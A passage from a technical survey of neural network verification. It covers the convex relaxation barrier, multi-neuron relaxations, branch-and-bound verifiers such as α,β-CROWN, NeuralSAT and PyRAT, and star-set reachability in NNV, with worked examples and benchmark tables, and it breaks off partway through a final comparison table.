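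α-CROWN can even do better than the linear program, because it can tighten l and u along the way, while the linear program takes them as fixed. Suppose the small network passes y through one more ReLU, r = ReLU(y). Since y is never negative, r always equals y. If the linear program starts from the CROWN limits of −2 and 3 for y, the triangle for the new neuron allows r = 1.2 where y = 0. α-CROWN can first raise the lower limit on y to 0, which makes the new neuron stable, so r − y is 0.

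A verifier could get the same effect by solving two linear programs per hidden neuron to find its limits, but large networks have millions of neurons. α,β-CROWN still uses the method that needs less computation. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 version optimises the hidden limits and the final bound together.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues showed that interval bounds, zonotopes, CROWN and several other methods all approximate one linear program, which uses the triangle for every unstable ReLU. Even with unlimited computing time, none of these methods can give a tighter bound than that program does when it starts from the tightest limits on the hidden neurons.

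Some researchers had used duality, where a verifier solves a companion problem in which every candidate solution gives a valid bound. Salman and colleagues proved that even the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem has the same best value as the ideal program, so it is subject to the same limit. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

The theoretical limit might matter little if existing methods were far below it, or if it lay close to the truth. To test both possibilities, Salman and colleagues solved the ideal program in full, using linear programs to bound every hidden neuron. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes and took more than 22 CPU-years. They compared the results with a fast 2018 method that propagates linear bounds through the network much as CROWN does, projected gradient descent, and the integer programming verifier of Tjeng and colleagues,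 which they stopped after an hour.

One set of experiments measured robust error on the MNIST test images. Robust error is the share of images that a network misclassifies, either unchanged or after some change of at most ε per pixel. Attacks give a lower limit on this share because they find actual errors, and verifiers give an upper limit because any image they cannot certify might be vulnerable. The networks below all have two hidden layers of 100 neurons each.

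| Training | ε | Attack | Integer programming | Ideal linear program | Fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18% to 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To keep the fast bound low | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

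In the third row, the fast bound certified about 29% of the images, the ideal program about 38%, and integer programming about 66%. The ideal program's extra computation therefore added only about ten percentage points over the fast bound. At least 27% of the test images were robust even though no method limited by the barrier could have proved it, even on a network with only 200 hidden neurons.

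Salman and colleagues also compared the largest change that a method could certify as harmless with the smallest change at which the attack found an error, using ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the smallest successful attack was typically 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest certified change for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times as large.

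Ten images is a small sample, and some of the gap may come from the attack, which can miss small harmful changes. The last row of the table shows how much each method contributed to the gap there, because integer programming finished and gave the true figure. The attack's figure was about one percentage point too low, and the ideal program's was almost three points too high. But that was the network whose training had already made it easy to verify, so the split could differ for other networks.

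I would not read these results as showing that relaxations are useless.

Salman and colleagues note that some applications can tolerate loose bounds, but the results show that a better algorithm for the same relaxation will not close the gap.

### Relaxing more than one neuron at a time

Salman and colleagues list three sources of imprecision. The limits l and u bound each neuron separately, so they don't capture how neurons in the same layer vary together. Loose limits in early layers make later ones looser. Every unstable ReLU also adds its own error.

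In the small network, the trouble is that the triangles ignore how z₁ and z₂ vary together. Their separate limits allow both to be 2 at once, but the input square forces |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, which is a diamond. A multi-neuron relaxation encloses several ReLUs together, and on the diamond the smallest convex enclosure of both satisfies

v₁ + v₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1.

Checking this at the four corners of the diamond is enough, because the left side is convex and the right side is linear. The two separate upper lines add up to the same expression with 2 in place of 1. The joint inequality gives y ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2, which is exact and proves that y stays below 2.5.

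*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier without grouping neurons. It tightens the relaxation of each single neuron by using the separate inputs that feed the ReLU instead of only their weighted sum z. In the small network, x₁ is at most 1, so v₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is at most 1 + x₂, and v₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2 again. In the paper's experiments, a fast propagation algorithm built on such inequalities outperformed the strongest possible method subject to the barrier. The common name "single-neuron barrier" is therefore a little misleading, because the limit applies only to methods that relax each ReLU using z alone.

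Semidefinite programming, which adds constraints on products of neuron values, is another alternative to the triangle relaxation. Salman and colleagues point out that it is tighter than the triangle on some networks and looser on others, such as those where a layer has only one neuron.

### What convex relaxations can and cannot express

Baader and colleagues studied continuous functions made of linear pieces, the kind that ReLU networks compute. They asked which of these functions have at least one ReLU network on which a relaxation is exact, rather than how loose the bounds are on a given network. A relaxation is exact if it returns the true range for every box of inputs.

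For functions of one input, better relaxations do help. Intervals can be exact for every function that only rises or only falls, but not for |x|. Linear bounds and the triangle relaxation can also be exact for every convex function, and a relaxation that treats a whole layer jointly can be exact for every function of one input.

With two inputs, the triangle already fails on max(x₁, x₂). A person can read off the range of this function on any box, since its highest value is the larger of the two upper limits. The obvious network for it computes x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On the unit square the ReLU's input runs from −1 to 1, so the upper line gives

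max(x₁, x₂) ≤ x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2,

which is 1.5 at the corner (1, 1), where the true value is 1.

Baader and colleagues proved that no alternative network avoids this overshoot. Any finite network has finitely many linear regions, so somewhere on the diagonal x₁ = x₂ there is a small neighbourhood where each ReLU either keeps its state or switches exactly on the diagonal. Within that neighbourhood, they could reduce the network to the obvious one without loosening the bounds, so the alternative overshoots too.

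However, Baader and colleagues also cite an earlier theorem about approximate bounds. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any chosen error, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are correct to within that error. So even max(x₁, x₂) has a network on which interval analysis, the crudest method, is almost exact. This is of little help in verification, because a verifier has to work with the network that training produced.

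That left open whether multi-neuron relaxations could be complete if given enough resources. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that they cannot. Even a relaxation that uses the smallest convex enclosure of each entire layer, which no practical tool could compute, fails on some networks.

Their example starts from the same input square, [−1, 1]². The first layer and its ReLUs turn the square into a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments that extend from the last two corners to (2, 0) and (0, 2). For each point (u₁, u₂) in this set, the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, and the lowest output is 1. But any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output is 0. Later layers cannot remove that point, because a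 layer-by-layer relaxation never tightens what it computed for earlier layers.

Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 raises the error from 1 to 1,000, and larger weights can raise it without limit. Enclosing several layers at once does not solve this in general. If each enclosure covers a fixed fraction of the layers, short of all of them, Mao and colleagues can insert dummy layers that pass their values on unchanged until the two halves of the example are too far apart for one enclosure to span both. The result extends to common smooth activation functions, and the proofs have been formalised in Lean, a language in which software checks each step.

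These are constructed worst cases, and they do not predict how loose the bounds will be on a trained network. Mao and colleagues also found an advantage for joint relaxations. Every continuous piecewise linear function can be computed by some network on which the whole-layer relaxation is exact, which is not true of the triangle relaxation. Their general construction is not useful as an algorithm because it clips the output to its true range, which must be known in advance. For max(x₁, x₂), though, the obvious network is sufficient. An enclosure that relates its single unstable ReLU to both values entering the layer gives the exact upper bound of 1 on the unit square.

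Mao and colleagues conclude that, for verifying a given network, a convex relaxation can only be part of a complete method, which must also split the problems that the relaxation leaves undecided.

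## Combining bounds with case splitting: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT

Exact search spends time checking on-off cases that a quickly computed bound could rule out, but such a bound used alone often ends in "unknown". Branch and bound combines the two. It bounds the output over the whole input set and, if that bound is too loose to prove the property, splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT all work this way, but they differ in how they compute the bounds and in what information they keep from closed cases.

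### The loop

The verifier keeps a list of undecided cases, which at the start contains only the full problem. It then repeats four steps:

1. Take a case from the list and compute a bound on the output.
2. If the bound proves the property for this case, discard the case.
3. Otherwise, run the network on a promising input, such as the one where the bound is worst. If the output violates the property, stop and report the counterexample.
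4. Otherwise, split the case in two, put both parts on the list and go back to step 1.

If the list becomes empty, the property holds, because the discarded cases together cover the whole input set.

In the small network, ReLU 1 receives z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and ReLU 2 receives z₂ = x₁ − x₂. The loop computes five bounds to prove that y stays below 2.5.

| Case | Upper bound on y | Its largest value | Next step |
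|---|---|---|---|
| No split | x₁ + 2 | 3 | split ReLU 1 |
| ReLU 1 inactive | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 2 | discard |
| ReLU 1 active | (3x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 | 3 | split ReLU 2 |
| ReLU 1 active, ReLU 2 inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | discard |
| Both active | 2x₁ | 2 | discard |

In the two cases that need a split, the bound reaches 3 at inputs such as (1, 1), but the network outputs only 2 there, so step 3 finds no counterexample.

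Computing five bounds is no improvement on checking the four cases in the full table, but the method saves work on larger networks. In an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs, settling one case after ten splits can eliminate up to 2²⁹⁰ combinations.

### Splitting the input box or the neurons

A verifier can also split the input box. Cutting the range of x₁ at 0 gives an upper bound of 1.33 on the left half of the square and 2.67 on the right half. Cutting the right half at 0.5 gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, which completes the proof. This proof also takes five bounds. A smaller box narrows the limits on every ReLU, which brings the upper line closer to the true graph.

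The two kinds of split behave differently when the property has no margin. The neuron splits in the table also prove the stronger claim that y never exceeds 2, because the bound is 2 in all three discarded cases. Input splits cannot prove this with these bounds, because every box at the corner (1, 1), however small, contains points on both sides of the diagonal x₁ = x₂, which leaves ReLU 2 unstable. For a small square box of side h at that corner, the bound is 2 + h/2.

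Neuron splitting therefore makes the loop complete, provided that the verifier can exactly solve any case in which every ReLU has a fixed state. There are at most 2ᵁ such cases for U unstable ReLUs. Input splitting eventually proves a property that holds with some margin, but it may run forever if the property holds with no margin.

The number of inputs usually determines whether splitting inputs or splitting neurons takes less computation. Halving every input range once produces 32 boxes for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and 2³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-10 image. Verifiers therefore tend to split inputs for controllers with few inputs, where one split tightens the bounds on many ReLUs at once, and to split neurons for image classifiers. Ladner and colleagues report that CORA splits inputs and neurons simultaneously.

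### Split conditions inside the bound

A neuron split adds a condition, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, that the bound should take into account. A linear programming solver can add it as another constraint, but such solvers are slow and hard to run in parallel on a graphics processor. CROWN is fast, but it minimizes a linear function over the whole box and cannot use the condition.

The loss affects the lower bound on y when both ReLUs are active and y = 2x₁. CROWN gives −2, at x₁ = −1, although no input with x₁ = −1 satisfies both z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0.

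Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, bring the conditions in through multipliers. Since z₁ and z₂ cannot be negative in this case, subtracting non-negative multiples of them from y can only lower the result:

y ≥ y − β₁z₁ − β₂z₂ = (2 − β₁ − β₂)x₁ + (β₂ − β₁)x₂.

The right-hand side is linear in the inputs, so its lowest value over the box is

−|2 − β₁ − β₂| − |β₁ − β₂|.

With β = (0, 0) this is CROWN's bound of −2. With β = (½, ½) it rises to −1, and with β = (1, 1) it reaches 0, the true minimum. For an inactive ReLU, whose z is at most 0, the method adds βz instead of subtracting it.

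Any non-negative multipliers β give a valid bound, so the verifier can improve β and the slopes α together by gradient steps and stop at any point. Wang and colleagues used 20 steps per bound. They also proved that the best α and β give the same bound as the linear program with the split conditions included, as long as both methods use the same limits on the hidden neurons.

The extra work is one term per ReLU layer, so a graphics processor can bound many cases in parallel. Wang and colleagues bounded 1,024 cases at a time on their smaller CIFAR-10 networks and up to 4,096 on some others, but only eight on a larger residual network.

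Multipliers also expose cases that contain no input at all. The network y′ from the first section has a third ReLU that is active only if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.99. If a split makes that ReLU active and ReLU 1 inactive, which requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, no input fits both conditions. Giving both conditions the same multiplier b adds

b(x₁ + x₂) − b(x₁ + x₂ − 1.99) = 1.99b

to the lower bound on 2.5 − y′. This term grows without limit as b increases, so the bound eventually becomes positive and the case closes. CROWN cannot detect the contradiction, and for this reason *Fast and Complete* still needed a linear programming solver to guarantee completeness.

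Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete without such a solver. Once every unstable ReLU has been split, only the multipliers remain to be optimised, and gradient steps with a suitable step size find their best values. In practice, searches usually finish or time out with many ReLUs still unsplit.

### What the faster bounds achieved

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three small CIFAR-10 classifiers, with 100 robustness properties each and a limit of one hour per property. The table shows the results for the classifier they call Base. The BaBSR rule estimates how much each possible split would tighten the bound. FSB computes bounds for BaBSR's best candidates before choosing among them.

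| Bounding method | Splitting rule | Average cases | Average time | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming solver | BaBSR | 1,021 | 2,368 s | 36 |
| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 509,609 | 226 s | 6 |
| β-CROWN | FSB | 208,018 | 118 s | 3 |

With the same splitting rule, β-CROWN processed about 2,250 cases per second, compared with 0.4 for the linear programming solver. The solver's figures come from its developers' report, so different hardware may account for some of the gap, but it could hardly account for a factor of 5,000. Switching to the better splitting rule then halved β-CROWN's average time.

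On a single processor core, β-CROWN with FSB averaged 249 seconds and timed out on four properties. Its average on the graphics processor was 118 seconds, about half as long, but timeouts distort this comparison. If each timeout counts as a full hour, the three on the graphics processor account for 108 of the 118 seconds. On that assumption, the solved properties took about 10 seconds each on the graphics processor and 110 on the single core.

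Splitting also gets past the convex relaxation barrier, which limits the bound for each case but not the whole proof. For an MNIST classifier trained on adversarial examples, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, CROWN certified 1.0% of 200 test images, and a linear program with tighter limits on the hidden layers certified 14.0%. β-CROWN with splitting certified 70.5%, taking an average of 21 seconds per image. Attacks found errors on enough images that no method could certify more than 76.5%.

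### Cutting planes

A verifier can also tighten the relaxation within each case by adding cutting planes, which are inequalities that all real behaviours of the network satisfy but some points in the relaxation violate. The previous section used one such inequality, the joint inequality, to prove the small network's property without any split.

GCP-CROWN (2022) builds cutting planes into bound propagation, with multipliers much like those for split conditions. Its cuts can come from an integer programming solver, which generates such inequalities routinely. BICCOS (2024) takes them from the search itself. Suppose a case closes with ReLU 3 active and ReLU 7 inactive, and let a be 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one. No counterexample can then have a₃ = 1 and a₇ = 0, which gives the inequality

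a₃ + (1 − a₇) ≤ 1.

This inequality can tighten bounds in other parts of the search, where the values of a₃ and a₇ are still open.

### Clipping away what is already proved

A bound that fails to prove the property on the whole box may still prove it on part of the box. On the small network, the first bound, y ≤ x₁ + 2, proves that y is below 2.5 wherever x₁ is below 0.5. Only the strip with x₁ ≥ 0.5 remains, and a new bound on that strip shows that y is at most 2.4. Two bounds therefore prove the property without a split.

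Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, turned this idea into two procedures that were added to α,β-CROWN that year. The one that needs less computation, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box. To find the limit on each input, it sets the other inputs to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy, then solves for that input. With a single constraint, the result is the smallest box that contains the undecided part. The verifier then updates the limits on hidden neurons from linear formulas it has already stored. In one example with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for a full propagation.

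These updates matter because β-CROWN's developers had found it too slow to recompute all the limits on hidden neurons for every case, and mostly kept the initial ones. Tighter limits can also stabilise ReLUs before the search splits them. Stabilising ten ReLUs reduces the worst-case number of cases by a factor of 1,024.

Complete clipping again uses multipliers, this time to apply the constraints directly to the limits of selected hidden neurons. It adjusts one multiplier at a time, which is exact for a single constraint but may not find the best limit with several. When both ReLUs of the small network are active, changing only β₁ or only β₂ cannot raise the lower limit above −2, so the procedure would stop there. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison with Gurobi, limited to ten iterations per problem, the average error was 0.00085 for clipping and a similar 0.0007 for Gurobi, and clipping was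 more than 880 times as fast.

Clipping reduced the number of cases α,β-CROWN needed on lsnc, a benchmark about the stability of neural network controllers, from 142 million to 66 million with the best version of relaxed clipping and to 5 million with complete clipping.

Running time fell much less because each case now takes longer, so a smaller search tree is a poor measure of progress on its own. On lsnc, complete clipping took 84 seconds and relaxed clipping took 98. On nn4sys, which covers networks used in computer systems such as databases, complete clipping examined the fewest cases but took 2,846 seconds, compared with 1,166 for relaxed clipping.

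On harder problems, the extra work shortens the total running time. Zhou and colleagues also tried to prove that the neural controller of a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, is stable over a large range of states. Without clipping, the search hit its three-day limit. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours and complete clipping in 22, after 1.1 billion cases. On a version with a larger region of states, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

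The same paper compares cutting planes and clipping on image classifiers, where the search splits neurons. The table gives the percentage of instances proved, and the last column gives the highest percentage that any verifier could prove.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 71.0 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
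| CIFAR-10, larger network | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |
| oval22 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| cifar100 | 59.5 | – | 60.5 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| tinyimagenet | 67.5 | – | 69.0 | 72.0 | 78.5 |

These are the developers' own tests, and *Clip-and-Verify* has five authors, three of whom also worked on BICCOS. The largest gains are on oval22, which has only 30 instances, so the rise from 66.7% to 90.0% is seven more proofs. Almost nothing is left to prove on MNIST, but 18.5% of the cifar100 instances remain undecided even with every addition switched on.

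### Networks with curved functions

A ReLU becomes exactly linear once its state is fixed, but a smooth activation function remains curved after any split. GenBaB, another part of α,β-CROWN, extends branch and bound to such functions. It can split a neuron's input z at any value s, into the cases z ≤ s and z ≥ s, and then computes new linear bounds on the function in each case.

The square function shows how splitting helps. On the interval from −1 to 1, the straight line that bounds z² from above lies up to 1 above the curve. After a split at 0, the largest gap in each half is 1/4, and after another round of splits it is 1/16. The gap never reaches zero, so a finite number of splits cannot make the relaxation exact. Wang and colleagues had already warned that completeness is difficult to guarantee for functions that are not piecewise linear.

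GenBaB lets α,β-CROWN split neurons in networks with curved functions, such as the sigmoid and trigonometric functions in the competition's power grid benchmark and the softmax in transformers. In tests on a vision transformer with about 76,000 parameters, attacks had found no counterexample to any instance. α,β-CROWN proved 59% of the instances without clipping and 61% with it, and clipping halved the average time per proof.

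### NeuralSAT: learning from closed cases

Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and colleagues based NeuralSAT on the design of modern logic solvers. One component treats the state of each ReLU as a true-or-false variable, assigns values to some of these variables and works out which other values must follow. Another uses over-approximation and linear programming to check whether a counterexample could still exist under those assignments. If none can, NeuralSAT records a clause, a logical rule that excludes that combination of values from the rest of the search.

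Suppose the small network had a third ReLU with little influence:

y″ = y + 0.1 · ReLU(x₂).

Its output never exceeds 2.1, so it also stays below 2.5. If a search happens to split ReLU 3 first, plain branch and bound has to repeat the five-bound proof in each half, for a total of 11 bounds. But the state of ReLU 3 doesn't affect any of the conclusions. After finishing one half, a solver that recognises this can record three clauses:

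- ReLU 1 cannot be inactive.
- ReLU 1 cannot be active while ReLU 2 is inactive.
- ReLU 1 and ReLU 2 cannot both be active.

Together the clauses exclude every combination, so the solver can rule out the other half by logic alone, and the total falls to six bounds. If the solver cannot determine that ReLU 3 was irrelevant, it has to include that ReLU's state in each clause, which makes the clauses useless in the other half.

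Reluplex could also jump back over several splits after a conflict, but a NeuralSAT clause applies for the rest of the search. A BICCOS inequality records the same kind of fact, but BICCOS uses it to tighten numerical bounds, whereas NeuralSAT uses it to skip combinations. NeuralSAT's developers also emphasise that it runs on a wide range of benchmarks without parameter tuning.

### PyRAT: refining zonotopes

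PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, uses zonotopes for the bounding step. Splitting the input box makes the strip around each unstable ReLU thinner. On the small network, narrowing the range of x₁ from [−1, 1] to [0.5, 1] reduces the height of each strip from 1 to 0.4 and the upper limit on y from 3 to 2.4. This upper limit matches the linear bound because the linear bound uses the same line as the upper edge of the strip.

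For small networks, PyRAT splits the inputs, guided by a heuristic called ReCIPH. For larger ReLU networks, it splits neurons and computes the bounds on a graphics processor. Kaulen and colleagues repeat the developers' claim that PyRAT is complete for ReLU networks. Completeness presumably depends on the neuron splits, since zonotopes with input splits alone would never prove that y is at most 2.

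In 2026, PyRAT's developers extended it to properties that involve several inputs or networks. Zonotopes suit these properties because two copies of a network can share noise terms. For example, if the copies receive x₁ and x₁ + d, the shared part cancels when PyRAT subtracts one copy's z₁ from the other's, leaving exactly d.

In the 2024 competition, the choice of method affected running time far more than the number of proofs on the small ACAS Xu networks. α,β-CROWN proved 138 instances in 281 seconds in total, NeuralSAT proved 138 in 1,317 seconds, and PyRAT proved 137 in 1,484 seconds, according to the competition figures reproduced in *Clip-and-Verify*.

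## Computing the whole output set: NNV and star sets

NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, can compute the reachable set, which contains exactly the outputs that the network can produce on the input set, and then check the property against it. It builds this set by keeping every case, whereas branch and bound discards each case once a bound has settled it.

*Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) shows that if the inputs to a ReLU network fill a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, then the reachable set of every layer is a union of polyhedra. Early programs worked on these polyhedra directly, which was slow because they had to keep converting between descriptions by faces and by corners. NNV avoids the conversion by storing each polyhedron as a star set.

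### How a star passes through a network

A star set consists of a centre c, basis vectors v₁ to vₘ, and linear constraints on the coefficients α₁ to αₘ:

{ c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ : Cα ≤ d }.

The star for the small network's input square has centre (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and constraints that keep α₁ and α₂ between −1 and 1. The coefficients are then x₁ and x₂. A zonotope is a star whose coefficients each range from −1 to 1 with no other constraints.

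An affine layer that computes Wx + b turns the centre c into Wc + b and each basis vector vᵢ into Wvᵢ. The constraints don't change, so the result is another star, which is exactly the layer's output set. In the small network, the new basis vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so z₁ = α₁ + α₂ and z₂ = α₁ − α₂.

NNV applies the ReLUs one neuron at a time. If a neuron's input z can be either positive or negative, NNV splits the star in two by adding the constraint z ≥ 0 to one copy and z ≤ 0 to the other. The first copy needs no other change, but in the second, NNV sets that neuron's entry to zero in the centre and in every basis vector. In the small network, splitting on two neurons produces four stars, and the output layer then adds the two entries in each star.

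| Constraints added | Basis vectors after the ReLUs | y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0 | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 2α₁ | 0 to 2 |
| α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 | (1, 0) and (1, 0) | α₁ + α₂ | 0 to 2 |
| α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0 | (0, 1) and (0, −1) | α₁ − α₂ | 0 to 2 |
| α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Since α₁ is x₁ and α₂ is x₂, these are the four formulas found by hand: 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 0. The union of the stars is the true range, [0, 2]. To prove that y stays below 2.5, NNV adds the constraint y ≥ 2.5 to each star and checks that none of them has a solution.

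### Every counterexample at once

The coefficients also describe the inputs, so NNV can trace any part of the output set back to the inputs that produce it. Suppose NNV were checking the false property that y stays below 1.5. Adding the constraint y ≥ 1.5 leaves α₁ ≥ 0.75 in the first star, α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1.5 in the second and α₁ − α₂ ≥ 1.5 in the third, and it empties the fourth. The three remaining regions cover 14% of the input square and contain every counterexample, whereas Reluplex would stop at the first one it found.

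Random tests of the network y′ nearly always missed its faulty corner. The exact method returns the inputs that violate y′ < 2.5 as two tiny triangles at (1, 1).

In *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues demonstrated this on an ACAS Xu network, using the inputs of property 3 and a made-up output condition that the network violates. The reachable set consisted of 421 stars, of which 60 reached the forbidden outputs, and building the complete set of counterexamples from them took about a second. They suggest using such sets as training data to make a network more robust. A stored reachable set also lets a user check further properties of the same inputs without repeating the main computation, which took about 95% of the time in their tests.

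The exact method was on average about 19 times as fast as Reluplex in these tests, but it ran on 90 processor cores, while Reluplex could use only one. On the network with 421 stars, the exact method took 790 seconds on one core and 80 seconds on ten, while Reluplex took 653 seconds. Most of the speed-up therefore came from processing stars in parallel. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that a later exact method, which tracks the faces of each polytope, outperformed exact stars on ACAS Xu.

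Each cut can double the number of stars, so a network with N neurons can produce up to 2ᴺ of them. The actual number is usually much smaller because many combinations of cuts produce empty sets. For example, y′ has three hidden ReLUs but six stars instead of eight, since its third ReLU can be active only where the first is.

Larger input sets leave fewer combinations empty. On an MNIST classifier with 140 neurons, the exact method proved robustness to changes of up to 0.0058 per pixel and ran out of memory beyond that. On four classifiers with 250 to 4,000 neurons, it reached the one-hour time limit.

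### One star instead of many

The approximate star avoids this growth by never cutting. For each unstable neuron, it adds one new coefficient for the neuron's output and three constraints, which are the three sides of the triangle relaxation. The small network gets two new coefficients, α₃ and α₄, with

α₃ ≥ 0, α₃ ≥ α₁ + α₂, α₃ ≤ (α₁ + α₂)/2 + 1,

and the same for α₄ with α₁ − α₂. The output is y = α₃ + α₄, and its range is [0, 3], as with any use of the triangle on this network.

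An approximate star grows by at most one coefficient and three constraints per neuron, but computing it still takes many linear programs. NNV needs limits l and u for each neuron, and finding them exactly takes two programs, which get larger with each layer. To save time, NNV first estimates the limits from the ranges of the coefficients alone, then solves the programs only for neurons whose sign the estimates don't determine. A relaxed star also skips a chosen share of these remaining programs and keeps the estimated limits instead. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) states that the relaxed star therefore contains the approximate star, which contains the exact set.

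In 2019, Tran and colleagues tested property 3 on eleven ACAS Xu networks. The approximate star proved it on all eleven, in under eight seconds each. Their own version of DeepPoly proved it on five and zonotopes on four.

A year later, *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) checked property 3 on all 45 networks. The exact method settled every case in 1,371 seconds and found that the property holds on 42. The approximate star method proved 29 of those 42 in 52 seconds. ReluVal, a tool based on interval arithmetic, also settled all 45 and was faster than the exact method, at 416 seconds.

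### Images

ImageStar extends the method to convolutional networks. The centre and the basis vectors become images, and the coefficients set how much of each basis image to add. A convolution slides a small filter over an image and computes weighted sums, which makes it an affine map. NNV applies the filter with its bias to the centre and without its bias to each basis image, and the result is exact. NNV handles average pooling and batch normalisation in the same way.

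Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block of pixels, requires cutting stars, as ReLU does. Suppose a block contains the values 4 + α and 3, with α between −2 and 2. The maximum is 4 + α when α ≥ −1 and 3 when α ≤ −1, so the exact method makes two stars. The approximate method keeps one star and represents the maximum by a new coefficient β, with β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3 and β ≤ 6.

*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to VGG16 and VGG19, image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters each. These networks are thousands of times larger than the ACAS Xu ones, but the input sets were tiny. Each was a piece of the straight line from a photograph of a bell pepper to an altered version that fools the network, and covered at most two ten-millionths of its length. Such a set has one coefficient,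 compared with 3,072 for a robustness box around a CIFAR-10 image.

On these sets, the exact method usually took one to four minutes. At 98% of the way to one altered image, it found inputs that VGG19 classifies as a strawberry, while the approximate star method could only return "unknown". Tran and colleagues conclude that all methods, including their own, can handle large networks only if the input set is small. The size of a verified network therefore means little without the size of the input set.

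They also tested sets of intermediate size, in which about 25 pixels of a handwritten digit could change independently. On a medium-sized MNIST classifier, the approximate star method verified 88 of 100 such sets, while their version of DeepPoly verified 38.

### From coarse to exact

The exact and approximate methods work best together. nnenum, a tool from Stony Brook University, uses star sets and ImageStars at several levels of abstraction. It tries a coarse enclosure first, then a tighter one, and splits a star only if neither proves the property. This search is a form of branch and bound in which each case is a star. Ladner and colleagues list nnenum as complete for ReLU networks.

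NNV follows a similar order in the competition, but it applies each method to the whole problem. In 2026 it first ran the network on a fixed number of sample inputs to look for a counterexample. If it found none, it computed a relaxed star, then a tighter approximate star, then the exact set where feasible, stopping when one of them proved the property or time ran out. The tighter approximate star uses zonotopes to identify stable neurons without solving linear programs.

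The developers now choose the starting point separately for each benchmark. In 2023 they used the same approach for all of them, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023).

### From NNV to NNV3

The 2020 version of NNV covered feedforward and convolutional networks, as well as control systems that contain a network. In 2023, NNV 2.0 added recurrent networks, networks that label every pixel of an image, and neural ordinary differential equations, whose layers describe continuous change over time. It also introduced the relaxed stars and support for the competition's file formats.

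*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which mainly widens the range of questions the tool can handle. VolumeStar represents videos and three-dimensional scans, GraphStar represents data on a graph such as a power grid, and ModelStar represents uncertainty in the network's own weights.

ModelStar can compute a layer's output set exactly when the input is a single point and only that layer's weights vary, because the unknown weights then multiply known numbers. It over-approximates when several layers vary. Tumlin and colleagues tested it on 100 MNIST images, with weight changes about as large as the rounding error of 8-bit storage. When one layer's weights varied by this amount, ModelStar proved that 69 images keep their correct label, compared with 13 for an earlier method. ModelStar does not yet model the arithmetic of a network that computes with 8-bit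 numbers.

The video test was much smaller, with ten clips of four frames each. VolumeStar proved seven robust to changes of up to 3/255 per pixel, in about 36 seconds each, and left three undecided.

NNV3 can also check fairness. On census data, it proved for 89% of the tested people that changing only a sensitive attribute would not change a small classifier's prediction. When the other attributes could vary too, by up to 0.1, the share fell to 22%. For a classifier with one wider layer, the shares were 87% and 27%, and the average time per person rose from 0.7 to 99 seconds.

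The same paper compares NNV3 with the commercial AI Verification Library from MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB. Each cell in the table gives the numbers of instances proved, violated and undecided, with a limit of 900 seconds per instance. The relaxed star skips half of the linear programs.

| Method | ACAS Xu property 3 | ACAS Xu property 4 | Reinforcement learning | Average time, property 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
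| MathWorks library | 0 / 3 / 17 | 0 / 1 / 19 | 20 / 11 / 19 | 0.06 s |
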